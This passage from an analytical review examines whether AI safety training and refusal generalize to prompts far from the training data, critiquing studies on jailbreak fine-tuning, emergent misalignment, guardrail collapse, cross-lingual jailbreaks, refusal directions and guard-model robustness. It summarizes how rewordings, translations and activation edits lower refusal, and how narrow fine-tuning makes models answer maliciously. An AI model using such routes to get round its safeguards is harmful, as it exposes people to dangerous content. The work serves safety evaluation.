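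These numbers measure the strength of the evidence that refusal varies with distance, not the size of the variation. For Mistral at rank 1, the refusal gap between near and far prompts is 28 points with the mean of tokens, where the evidence is 6.7, and 22 points with the last token, where the evidence is 841. With the mean of tokens, few panel prompts probably lie beyond the drop, since the far level is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

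The fit also assumes that all prompts at the same distance have the same chance of a refusal. But the model may refuse one prompt in all ten samples and another at the same distance in none, and then ten samples from one prompt carry much less information than single samples from ten prompts. If the correlation between two samples from the same prompt is 0.5, ten samples carry as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent ones. Evidence in the thousands would still be strong after such a correction, but evidence of 6.7 might not be.

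The choice of embeddings adds some further doubt, because Wang and colleagues built the panel with seven kinds of embedding in mind but report three, which they say give strong results for all the models. They call refusal "highly correlated" with distance in their abstract, but give no correlation coefficient and no measure of how well distance predicts the refusal rate of a single prompt.

### Is the generalisation only local?

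For at most two of the three models, the results on distant prompts support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning on jailbreaks "induces only local generalization". Suppose that each model refused distant prompts at its average rate before fine-tuning. With the spectral embedding, refusal of these prompts would then have fallen from 0.30 to 0.22 for Llama and from 0.29 to 0.26 for Qwen, so training didn't increase it. But Mistral's refusal would have risen from 0.12 to 0.57 after training on 47 prompts. With the other two embeddings, all three models refuse distant prompts at rates well above their original averages.

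The supposition may be wrong, though, because refusal before the fine-tuning could also vary with distance. Wang and colleagues plot the original refusal rates next to the new ones, but they fit their curves only to refusal after training, not to the increase. Suppose a model originally refuses 40 percent of near prompts and 10 percent of distant ones, and training then makes it refuse 60 percent of the prompts it used to comply with at every distance. Refusal rises to 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.76 for near prompts and 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.64 for distant ones. The new curve slopes down, although the training worked equally well at every distance and refusal rose by more percentage points for the distant prompts.

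Distance from the training prompts also partly measures how unusual a prompt is. The 47 training prompts came from the most crowded parts of the collection, so a prompt far from all of them tends to be atypical for WildJailbreak. Atypical prompts might be longer or better disguised, and models might refuse them less often regardless of the training data. The experiment does not separate this possibility from an effect of distance.

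The mean refusal rates may also be misleading, because about 87 percent of the panel prompts were chosen for being close to the training prompts. If a model refused 87 percent of those and 40 percent of the random sample, its mean over the panel would be 81 percent, the same as Llama's, but its refusal rate on a typical WildJailbreak prompt would be nearer to 40 percent. The paper does not report separate results for the random sample, which would give the simplest estimate of how well the training generalized.

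"Far" also has a narrow meaning here, because every panel prompt comes from one dataset of adversarial, harmful prompts. The results do not cover another language, a cipher or a dataset by different writers. Each combination of model and rank was trained with only one seed. It would be useful to measure how much the distance curve varies between fine-tuning runs, since Chang and colleagues found that failures vary between pretraining runs on the same data.

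The amount of training affects the result too. In a preliminary sweep, Qwen's mean refusal rose by no more than 2 points with up to 800 training examples, and by about 45 points with 1,600. Wang and colleagues chose settings at which each model's refusal had roughly levelled off. A curve of refusal against distance might look quite different if measured earlier in training.

The fine-tuning did little other damage. Accuracy on 200 general-knowledge questions changed by at most 2 percentage points, and no model refused more than one of 30 harmless requests. With so few requests, however, the true refusal rate could still be above 10 percent. The models may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The experiment didn't test this, because all the harmless requests were in plain wording, without the disguises used in the jailbreaks.

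None of this makes the basic result unlikely. Across three model families, two ranks and three embeddings, refusal was clearly lower at the far end in 17 of the 18 combinations. The exception was Qwen at rank 2 with the mean of tokens, where the best curve peaked in the middle. But the evidence supports only the claim that refusal was weaker far from the new training prompts.

### Misaligned answers and distance from the training data

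Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful responses can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may give malicious answers to everyday questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this effect also weakens with distance.

They trained six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on four datasets (insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports), covering twelve of the 24 possible pairs of model and dataset. The test prompts were 822 real user requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Li and colleagues had kept only requests that a small model answered maliciously when told to be evil. GPT-5.4 scored each fine-tuned model's answers from 0 (benign) to 100 (evil).

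They measured distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity between a test prompt's activation and the centroid of the training prompts' activations, both taken from the original model. They sorted the test prompts by distance, divided them into bins of at most 20, and correlated the bins' average distances with their average scores. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over the twelve pairs, so answers tended to be less evil farther from the training data. Before fine-tuning, the average correlation in the same models was only −0.07. This comparison shows that the pattern was absent before training, which the refusal experiment did not establish.

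The averaging makes the relationship look tighter than it is for single prompts, because differences between prompts at the same distance largely cancel within a bin. If the relationship is linear and these differences are independent, a correlation of −0.23 across single prompts becomes about −0.73 across bins of 20. At −0.23, distance explains only about 5 percent of the variation in how evil the individual answers are. The main results also use the layer that gave the best correlation for each pair, although the pattern held across many layers.

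Some of the correlation may come from how open-ended the prompts are. A request such as "write me a poem" leaves more room for a malicious answer than a request for a translation. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how open-ended each prompt was. For the three advice datasets, the more open-ended prompts were also closer to the training data, so open-endedness rather than distance could explain the misalignment. For insecure code, open-ended prompts were not clearly closer, but misalignment still fell with distance. The insecure-code results are therefore better evidence for an effect of distance than those from the other eight pairs.

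Another comparison uses the same prompts and distances but makes the models malicious without any training. Li and colleagues either instructed the original models to be evil or showed them eight examples of evil answers. If some prompts simply invite evil answers, and these happen to lie close to the training data, the correlation should appear here too. The table gives the correlations for models trained on insecure code, this time with all 2,000 unfiltered requests:

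| Model | Fine-tuned | Told to be evil | Shown eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |
| Average | −0.745 | −0.082 | +0.429 |

Li and colleagues conclude from the averages that only fine-tuned models show the pattern. That is true of the two Qwen models and Gemma. But when Olmo was only told to be evil, its correlation was as strong as after fine-tuning, so the nature of the prompts could explain all of Olmo's result. The average in that column is near zero because a strong negative value and a strong positive one cancel out.

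For Gemma trained on insecure code, using straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity reverses the sign of the correlation, so the model seems more evil farther from the training data. The activations at the layer used all point in nearly the same direction but vary a lot in length, so straight-line distance mostly measures length (the two have a correlation of 0.99 across bins), and longer activations went with more evil answers. Cosine similarity ignores length. The refusal experiment in *The Evaluation Game* used straight-line distance, and two of its three embeddings are not scaled to a common length, so the same problem could have affected it. The third, the spectral embedding, always has length 1 and gave the clearest results.

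The most important limit for safety testing is that distance did not predict the effect of rewording. Li and colleagues either paraphrased eight questions or added a few random tokens to the end of them. The random tokens alone changed a model's average score on a question by 50 to 75 points. Within a question, the correlation between distance and evil answers ranged from −0.23 to +0.07. Many jailbreaks are rewordings of a familiar request, so a distance measure that works between topics may fail on them.

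Li and colleagues predicted how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were better with a direction in activation space than with a distance. They fitted a linear model to the answers to the 822 prompts, using the original model's activations relative to the training centroid as inputs. Its predictions for the reworded questions correlated with the actual scores at 0.33 to 0.75. This agrees with the earlier finding that it matters whether an attack moves towards the answered prompts or away from them. However, fitting the direction requires scored answers from the fine-tuned model, so unlike a distance, it can't be used to forecast failures before training.

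In another experiment, they rewrote the training datasets to switch the format between requests for advice and programming tasks while keeping the content the same. The test questions are conversational, so the advice format is closer to them. Misalignment was 52.5 percent lower on average after training on the programming format. The test questions were the same each time, so their difficulty cannot explain this difference. However, the rewriting may have changed more than the distance, since a model might learn bad medical advice less thoroughly from a function that returns it.

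### Transfer at a fixed distance

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied how much of a trained behaviour appears in a new domain. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user excessively. They trained on questions from one domain, such as medicine, and tested on questions from that domain and several others, such as cooking and home repairs. They varied the learning rate, the length of training, the amount of data and other settings, and recorded how often the behaviour appeared in each domain. They did not measure distances between domains.

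For a given pair of domains, the rates from different models and settings fell close to one line:

Φ⁻¹(p_new) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

Here p_trained and p_new are the rates of the behaviour in the training domain and the new domain. The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 98 percent becomes 2. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe advice on 50 percent of medical questions would do so on 31 percent of home repair questions. The home repair rate would be 54 percent if the medical rate were 84 percent, and 76 percent if it were 98 percent.

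The lines explained at least 90 percent of the variation in all 14 pairs of domains. Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder, with a median of 94 percent of the variation explained for flattery and 67 percent for unsafe advice.

Any distance between the medical questions and the repair questions that is measured before training is the same for every fine-tuned version of a given model. Yet the rate of the trained behaviour on repair questions ranged from low to high, depending on how thoroughly the model had learned it. Distance alone therefore cannot give a failure rate. If the same holds for refusal, two safety-trained models can have the same distance to a test set and very different refusal rates on it, because one learned to refuse its training prompts better.

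The slope, β, can also depend on which layers are trained. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at the start of the network, β for unsafe advice from medicine to home repairs was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The slope was lower for the last layers in all ten domain pairs for unsafe advice. Changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) hardly affected it. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference, and models flattered users about as often in the new domains as in the training domain.

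The coverage theory assigns one radius to fine-tuning, but these results suggest that the radius would depend on the behaviour, how much the model trains and which layers change. A next step would be to measure the distance between each pair of domains and test whether it predicts α or β, although with 14 pairs only a strong relationship would be detectable. Refusal also differs from these behaviours in that developers want it to spread to every harmful request and to no harmless ones.

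### Distance between two training sets

When someone fine-tunes a model after its safety training, the distance between the safety training data and the fine-tuning data also matters. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared these two datasets in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. Neither is the test set, so their results do not show whether a model fails more on test prompts that are far from the safety training data.

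The researchers trained base versions of Llama 2 on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus a selection of harmful prompts from BeaverTails, paired with safe responses. To select these safety examples, they ranked them by average cosine similarity to the later fine-tuning data and took the 5,000 most similar, the 5,000 least similar or a random 5,000. They also tried sets of 1,000. The vector for each example came from the last token of the response, so the similarity reflects the responses as well as the prompts.

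After the safety training, they fine-tuned each model on one of four datasets: 100 harmless requests for lists, 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, a general instruction set called Alpaca, or SAMSum, a set of chat summaries. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on a separate safety test, HEx-PHI, for models with 5,000 safety examples:

| Later fine-tuning data | 7B: similar / random / dissimilar | 13B: similar / random / dissimilar |
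|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 / 6.7 / 6.7 | 16.7 / 11.3 / 10.3 |
| Lists | 74.3 / 72.7 / 71.7 | 70.3 / 69.7 / 67.3 |
| Harmful answers | 67.0 / 66.7 / 69.7 | 80.7 / 78.3 / 76.3 |
| Alpaca | 44.7 / 41.3 / 39.7 | 52.8 / 53.3 / 48.7 |
| SAMSum | 39.0 / 36.7 / 35.7 | 80.3 / 76.3 / 70.0 |

Models whose safety data resembled the later fine-tuning data usually ended up more harmful. Hsiung and colleagues call this pattern consistent, but the 7B model trained on harmful answers is an exception. Most of the differences are small. The scores move in steps of a third of a point, which suggests 300 test prompts. At a rate of 40 percent, the difference between two independent sets of 300 responses has a standard error of about 4 points. The gap between similar and dissimilar data for the 7B model never exceeds 5 points here. The steady direction across tasks is therefore more convincing than any single result.

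The largest gap in the table, 10.3 points for the 13B model after SAMSum, overstates the effect on durability because the 13B models with similar safety data were already about 6 points more harmful before the later fine-tuning (averaged over the models for all four tasks). The later fine-tuning added about 64 points for the similar data and 60 for the dissimilar data. In some cases, the amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. With random safety data, the 7B model scored 41.3 percent after Alpaca if it had seen 5,000 safety examples and 56.3 percent if it had seen 1,000.

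Hsiung and colleagues propose that when the safety data and the later training data are similar, they activate the same parts of the network, so the later training overwrites the weights that produce refusals. To test this, they tracked the 7B model during fine-tuning on harmful answers, with 1,000 safety examples. All three versions started at about 21 percent. After five steps, the model with similar safety data was at 73 percent and the other two were at 70 percent. The gap is in the predicted direction but too small to be much evidence for the mechanism.

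The selection may have changed other things as well. The dissimilar safety examples had a wider range of similarity scores, so they may have been more varied. They may also have been closer to the prompts in HEx-PHI. Measuring the distance from HEx-PHI to each safety set would have helped rule out this second possibility.

Both this result and the refusal experiment, where being close to the training data went with more refusal, fit the idea that training mostly changes a model's behaviour near the training examples. Nearby examples that teach refusal improve it there, but later ones that teach something else can undo it. When a developer fine-tunes a model after its safety training, the distance from a test prompt to the safety data may therefore be a poor guide to refusal unless the developer also knows how close the later data are to the prompt.

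### A design that isolates distance

In the refusal experiment, the near and far prompts were different requests, so they could also differ in how well the request was disguised, how severe the harm was and how often the model refused to begin with. Using the same test prompts with different training sets avoids this problem, provided each prompt is close to one set and far from another.

Suppose one model trains on requests similar to a test question about picking locks, and another trains on requests similar to a test question about phishing. The refusal rates are invented:

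| Test request | Trained near the lock request | Trained near the phishing request |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a lock | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Writing a phishing email | 0.40 | 0.70 |

If we had only the first model, we would see a refusal rate of 0.90 for the near request and 0.40 for the far one, a gap of 50 percentage points. But the refusal rate for each request falls by only 30 points when the training data are farther from it. The remaining 20 points come from other differences between the two requests.

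A full experiment would use many requests and training sets. One could divide a pool of harmful requests into, say, 24 clusters by content and train each model on a random 12 of them, with the same number of prompts and repetitions every time. Each test request would then have close training prompts in about half the models. To get intermediate distances, one could remove every training prompt within a chosen distance of the test requests and vary that distance between models. The analysis would fit

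log(p / (1 − p)) = a_i + b_m + f(d_im)

where p is the refusal rate of model m on request i, and d_im is the distance from that request to the model's training prompts. The term a_i absorbs whatever is constant about the request, including its difficulty, its severity and its refusal rate before training. The term b_m absorbs how readily model m refuses in general, which the persona results suggest will vary even with similar data. What remains, f, is the effect of distance.

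The formula assumes that distance has the same effect on every request. The model may still refuse severe requests at a greater distance from the training data than mild ones, so it would make sense to rate severity in advance and fit a separate curve for each level. The experiment should exclude requests that the model always refuses before training, because training cannot raise their refusal rate.

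The design should also include harmless requests at the same range of distances. If the model also refuses those more often near the training data, part of the apparent protection is wrongful refusal. Rewordings need a separate analysis that keeps the request constant and changes only its disguise, because the emergent-misalignment results suggest that distance may predict refusal across topics but not across wordings of the same request.

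The experimenters would have to choose the embedding, the layer and the distance formula before seeing any results, then test f on new requests. A useful benchmark is to predict refusals using only the refusal rate before training and the model's average refusal rate. If adding distance doesn't improve those predictions, it has little practical value, even if there is strong evidence that f isn't flat.

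Such an experiment is feasible at the scale of the existing one. Wang and colleagues used a few GPU-hours per run for fine-tuning, sampling and judging, so 20 training sets with three seeds each would take a few hundred GPU-hours.

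## Tests of finished models: nearby prompts that fail and distant prompts that hold

Most safety tests use finished models, whose developers chose the safety training data and rarely publish it, so an evaluator controls only the test prompts. These tests cover many more models, including widely used products, and many more kinds of prompt than the controlled fine-tuning experiments. But an evaluator without the training data can't measure a prompt's distance from it and needs a substitute, such as the distance from another test prompt, a change of language, or the date when the prompt first appeared in public. The results are informative about distance from the training data only if the substitute tracks that distance well.

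A finished product may also contain more than one safety system. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tests current models and separates the provider's input classifier, the model's own refusal and a filter on the output. It reports that on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the classifier blocked 17.4 percent of prompts to Claude Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2 percent. Nearly three quarters of the wrong refusals therefore came from a classifier with its own training data, so distance from the model's safety data can't explain them.

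### Prompts close to a refused one

*Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model that refuses a harmful prompt also refuses ordinary prompts close to it in meaning. The paper uses the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, as seeds. A prompt counts as a neighbour of a seed if it resembles text people naturally write and its embedding, from an external encoder, is within a chosen cosine distance of the seed's.

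For each seed they had about 1,000 paraphrases and about 1,000 more varied questions on the same matter. A language model judged whether each response was harmful. Each cell with two numbers gives the varied questions first and the paraphrases second:

| Model | Seeds answered harmfully | Seeds with at least 1 failing neighbour | Seeds with at least 10 | Average failures per 1,000 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
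| GPT-4o | 0 | 89 / 67 | 68 / 38 | 36 / 22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 91 / 53 | 50 / 24 | 19 / 15 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 89 / 68 | 68 / 33 | 45 / 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29 | 99 / 92 | 89 / 84 | 123 / 264 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 11 | 96 / 88 | 76 / 80 | 71 / 182 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 97 / 91 | 79 / 90 | 95 / 357 |

The first three models refused every seed, but about 90 percent of the seeds had at least one varied neighbour that the model answered harmfully. That figure applies to someone who can try 1,000 prompts. For a single prompt, the failure rate was 2 to 4.5 percent, so the models still refused the great majority of neighbours.

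Counting seeds with at least one failure also magnifies the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, about 63 percent of seeds would appear to have a failing neighbour even if the model never failed. Errors at that rate could not explain why half or more of the seeds had at least ten failing neighbours. A stricter test on GPT-4 counted a prompt as failing only if it produced a harmful answer in at least three of four attempts, and 82 percent of seeds still had a failing varied neighbour.

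Addepalli and colleagues also report that attack success falls as neighbours get more similar to the seed. Their plot for GPT-3.5 Turbo shows success still close to 80 percent at a cosine similarity of 0.7. That figure must be a share of seeds, because only about 12 percent of the varied questions succeeded against that model. A stricter similarity cut-off leaves fewer neighbours per seed, so the share of seeds with at least one success would fall even if distance had no effect. If every neighbour had a 2 percent chance of success, 50 neighbours would produce at least one success for 64 percent of seeds, and 10 neighbours for 18 percent. Plotting the success rate per prompt would avoid this problem.

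Comparing paraphrases with varied questions is more informative. Paraphrases are presumably closer to the seed. The three models that refused every seed failed less often on paraphrases than on varied questions, but the other three failed two to four times as often on paraphrases. We would expect this pattern if the first three models had learned to refuse the seeds, or prompts much like them, and this also protected them against nearby prompts. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that the seeds may be in those models' training data, but they could not check this, and the two groups of models differ in other ways, including age.

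If a seed is in the safety data, its failing neighbours are close to a training prompt, because their distance from the nearest training prompt cannot exceed their distance from the seed. Otherwise, they could be any distance from the training prompts. Perplexity would probably not have identified the failing neighbours either, since the varied questions had log-likelihoods similar to those of the seeds.

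These six models are now old. In five newer Qwen3.5 models, *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that small changes of wording lowered the refusal of harmful prompts by 8 to 20 percentage points, with the smallest drop in the largest model. However, the share of responses that a guard model judged harmful rose by at most 2.6 points, so most of the lost refusals evidently did not become answers that the guard considered harmful. The same caution applies to the seed prompts. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, current models refused between 70 and 96 percent of 97 harmful JailbreakBench prompts, but a response without a refusal may still be safe. Repeating the neighbour experiment on current models would therefore require judging harm as well as counting refusals.

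### The same request in another language

Translation replaces nearly every word of a prompt but leaves the request unchanged. If refusal depended on wording shared with the safety training data, a model trained only on English safety data would fail to refuse harmful prompts in any other language.

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, gave six models 200 plain harmful requests from HarmBench in ten languages. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses in six of them:

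| Model | English | German | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 | 17.0 | 26.5 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5 | 14.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 13.5 | 46.5 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |

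GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 refused about as reliably in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu as in English. With 200 prompts, most of the differences between languages for these two models could be due to chance. On the 520 prompts of AdvBench, neither model gave more than 1.6 percent unsafe responses in any language. Llama-3.1-8B gave 1.7 percent unsafe responses in English and 52 percent in Bengali.

Every model received the same translated prompts, so the distance from any given English training prompt was also the same. The gap between GPT-4o at 8 percent and Llama-3.1-8B at 54 percent must come from something else, such as the models' ability in Bengali, how well they learned to refuse, or the languages in their safety data. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their models on refusals in all ten languages, which would put these prompts fairly close to the safety data. Without access to that data,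 an outsider cannot tell whether the models kept refusing on distant prompts or the prompts were closer than they seemed.

Atil and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.70 between a model's general accuracy in a language and its rate of unsafe responses. This pools models and languages, so part of it may simply reflect that the models that are best at everything are also the safest. The correlation doesn't rule out mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities generalize further than its refusals, because a model can be weak in a language and still understand a short harmful request. In Swahili, Qwen2.5-7B gave fewer than half as many unsafe HarmBench responses as the larger Qwen2.5-14B, although it was less safe in English. This suggests that understanding matters, because Atil and colleagues labeled invalid responses separately and left them out of the unsafe rate, so a model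 that failed to understand a request would have looked safe.

Refusal might transfer between languages partly because they share a mechanism inside the model. Earlier studies had found a single direction in activation space that controls refusal, and removing it makes a model answer harmful prompts. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that a direction taken from one language in which the model refuses well also controls refusal in others. A prompt in a new language might then trigger refusal without any safety data in that language, as long as the model represents the request as harmful and its activations move along the shared direction.

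But a shared direction does not guarantee a refusal. Removing the English direction can stop the refusals that occur in Bashkir, yet an ordinary harmful request in Bashkir may not move the activations far enough to cause one. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) tested languages with less training text, including Bashkir, Tajik and Belarusian. Directions from languages in which the model refuses at least some of the time transferred broadly, but those from languages in which it hardly refuses did not reliably control refusal in any language, including others with few refusals.

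The study adjusted for a ceiling effect. If a model already answers 95 percent of harmful requests in a language, removing a refusal direction can add at most 5 points, so a small change would be weak evidence about whether the direction works. After the adjustment, the geometric alignment of two languages' refusal directions still did not straightforwardly predict whether one language's direction would control refusal in the other. Distance measured inside a model can therefore mislead, because two languages can look alike in activation space and still differ in how refusal behaves.

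### Guard models on public and new prompts

Some evaluators compare prompts from public benchmarks with prompts that nobody has published. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones and gave separate results for nine. The last column of the table is a calculation from Young's overall figures, explained below:

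| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Gap in points | Gap expected from the mix of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 2.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 4.4 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 14.2 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 15.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 3.4 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 20.1 |
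| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 23.8 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 2.1 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

The two sets contain very different shares of harmless prompts. By Young's totals, about 500 of the public prompts are harmless, mostly ordinary conversations, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guard that calls nearly everything safe therefore scores much better on the public set. Across both sets, LlamaGuard-3-8B was right on 97.3 percent of harmless prompts and 21.8 percent of harmful ones. If it had those rates in each set, its accuracy would be about 51 percent on the public set and 27 percent on the new one. That difference accounts for 23.8 points of its actual 26.2-point gap.

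The mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains very little of the largest gap. If Qwen3Guard was equally accurate on harmless prompts in both sets, it caught about 91 percent of the public harmful prompts and 30 percent of the new ones. Young's margin of error for the new set, 8.2 points, is far too small to explain this difference.

Young suggests that the guards may have overfitted to public benchmarks or seen them in training, but acknowledges that contamination is unproven. The new prompts also differ from the blunt JailbreakBench prompts, since many present a harmful request as a business or research matter and avoid openly harmful words. Some may not be harmful at all. One of Young's examples is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", and a guard that calls this safe is arguably right.

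Within the public set, the guards' combined error rate was 9 to 28 percent on the JailbreakBench categories and about 55 to 57 percent on two collections of jailbreaks. Guard developers had access to all of these prompts, so a prompt was not easy just because it was public. A test could separate novelty from explicitness by comparing new, blunt prompts with public prompts in business framing.

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop. ProtectAI v2, a detector with 184 million parameters, had an F1 score of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model generated for the study, and 0.000 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts. The researchers describe the 50 prompts as overlapping with public data and the JailbreakBench prompts as unseen, and they interpret the drop as evidence of memorisation.

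Their table lists 0.000 as the best F1 at any threshold, which cannot be right. Half of the 200 prompts are harmful, so a detector that flagged every prompt would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The zero must come from a threshold at which the detector caught no harmful prompts. Its AUROC on the same prompts was 0.600, so it still ranked harmful prompts slightly above harmless ones.

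The task also changed. ProtectAI v2 detects prompt injection, and a plain harmful request contains none, so a detector can do its intended job perfectly and still let every such request through. In terms of the domain-adaptation bound, the correct label has changed, and no distance between the inputs would show that.

Neves and colleagues inferred novelty from dates, and Young inferred it from who wrote the prompts, so JailbreakBench is "unseen" in one study and "public" in the other. Neither study measured how far its prompts were from any guard's training data. Even a rough comparison with one guard's published training data would have been more informative than the label.

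### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

Closeness to refused training examples can also cause wrong refusals. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied defences against prompt injection. They used 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, then removed those words and tested five guards again. The table gives the percentage of these harmless prompts that each guard rejected:

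| Guard | With the words | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 87.6 | 86.7 |

The words themselves raised rejection by 1 to 30 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of up to 50 points comes from comparing these prompts with a different collection of harmless prompts, of which LakeraGuard rejected 9.1 percent. Removing the words lowered that guard's rejection rate by 11 points, so most of the difference came from something else about the prompts.

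Li and colleagues did not measure distances, but a harmless prompt with attack words is closer in wording to the attack examples than the same prompt without those words. A measure of shared wording would probably have predicted some of these errors if it had compared the prompts only with the attack examples, not with the whole training set.

Another experiment found wrong refusals that a measure of shared wording would miss. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and scored the responses separately. A Llama 3 model fine-tuned with a defence called StruQ refused 6 percent of the first questions and 90 percent of the second. Without the defence, the model refused 0.5 percent of the first and 4 percent of the second. They attribute this to the defence's training data, in which the attack usually comes late in the prompt. Swapping the two questions would leave almost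 all of the prompt's n-grams unchanged, so the n-gram overlap would hardly change, even though the refusal rate for each question would change greatly.

Distance in meaning has a similar limitation. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) found that models accept one phrasing of a harmless request and reject a close paraphrase, which the overall rate of wrong refusals does not show. These contradictions were widespread in some models and concentrated in particular kinds of request in others. Distance in meaning cannot explain them, because two paraphrases are nearly the same distance from any training prompt.

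Progress on an older test may also fail to carry over to a newer one. Current models wrongly refuse only 0.4 to 2.8 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, but 15.2 to 45.2 percent of those in the newer FalseReject. Developers may have trained their models on prompts like those in XSTest, but FalseReject may also be harder because its prompts are deliberately adversarial. The guard-model tests are ambiguous in the same way.

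### A comparison from code security

Research on software vulnerabilities shows what such tests can reveal when the training data are available. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish vulnerable functions from their repaired versions. The two versions differ by only a few lines, much as a harmful request can differ from a harmless one by a few words.

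They embedded each function with CodeBERT, a small model for program code, and rescaled the embeddings so that no direction of high variance dominated. They defined distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity between a test function and its nearest training function. They sorted the test functions into ten equal groups by distance in the embeddings of a fine-tuned CodeBERT classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell from 83.4 percent in the closest group to 47.9 percent in the farthest, which is no better than guessing.

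Despite the drop between the extreme groups, distance only weakly predicts errors on single functions, with an AUROC of 0.593 for ranking errors. Distances measured in CodeBERT before fine-tuning ranked the errors of a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier even more weakly, with an AUROC of 0.556.

Distance did not determine the CodeBERT classifier's accuracy on different kinds of new code, either. Functions from vulnerabilities disclosed later than the training data were the farthest away in the original model's embeddings, with a mean distance of 0.705, and the classifier was right on 57.4 percent of them. Functions from software projects absent from the training data were closer, at about 0.65, but accuracy was only 51.7 percent. Accuracy also differed between two types of flaw with nearly equal mean distances. It was 72.2 percent for the type at 0.546 and 54.2 percent for the type at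 0.566.

Ievtushenko and colleagues then looked only at repaired functions and measured how much closer each was to vulnerable training functions than to repaired ones. The classifier gave false alarms on 9.4 percent of the tenth with the lowest scores on this measure and 58.8 percent of the tenth with the highest. The measure distinguished false alarms from correct classifications with an AUROC of 0.636.

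It also helps explain the result for new projects. The repaired functions from these projects were the only group closer on average to the centre of the vulnerable training code than to the centre of the repaired training code, although they were not the most distant functions. The activation studies described earlier found the same pattern for jailbreaks, which succeeded when they resembled answered prompts.

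Distance may predict refusal better than it predicted the code classifiers' errors. Those classifiers were right only about 61 to 63 percent of the time overall, so many of their errors probably had little to do with distance. If a model refuses 98 percent of familiar harmful prompts, a fall in refusal far from the training data would be easier to detect.

### Which failures a distance would have flagged

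To judge what a distance would have added to these tests, suppose that the language models' safety data consisted of plain English requests that included the JailbreakBench seeds, and that the guards' data consisted of typical blunt prompts and attacks. Only the last row of this table rests on a measured distance from known training data:

| Failure | Distance in wording | Distance in meaning |
|---|---|---|
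| GPT-4o answers a question related to a refused seed | Flagged if the wording changed enough | Missed for close neighbours |
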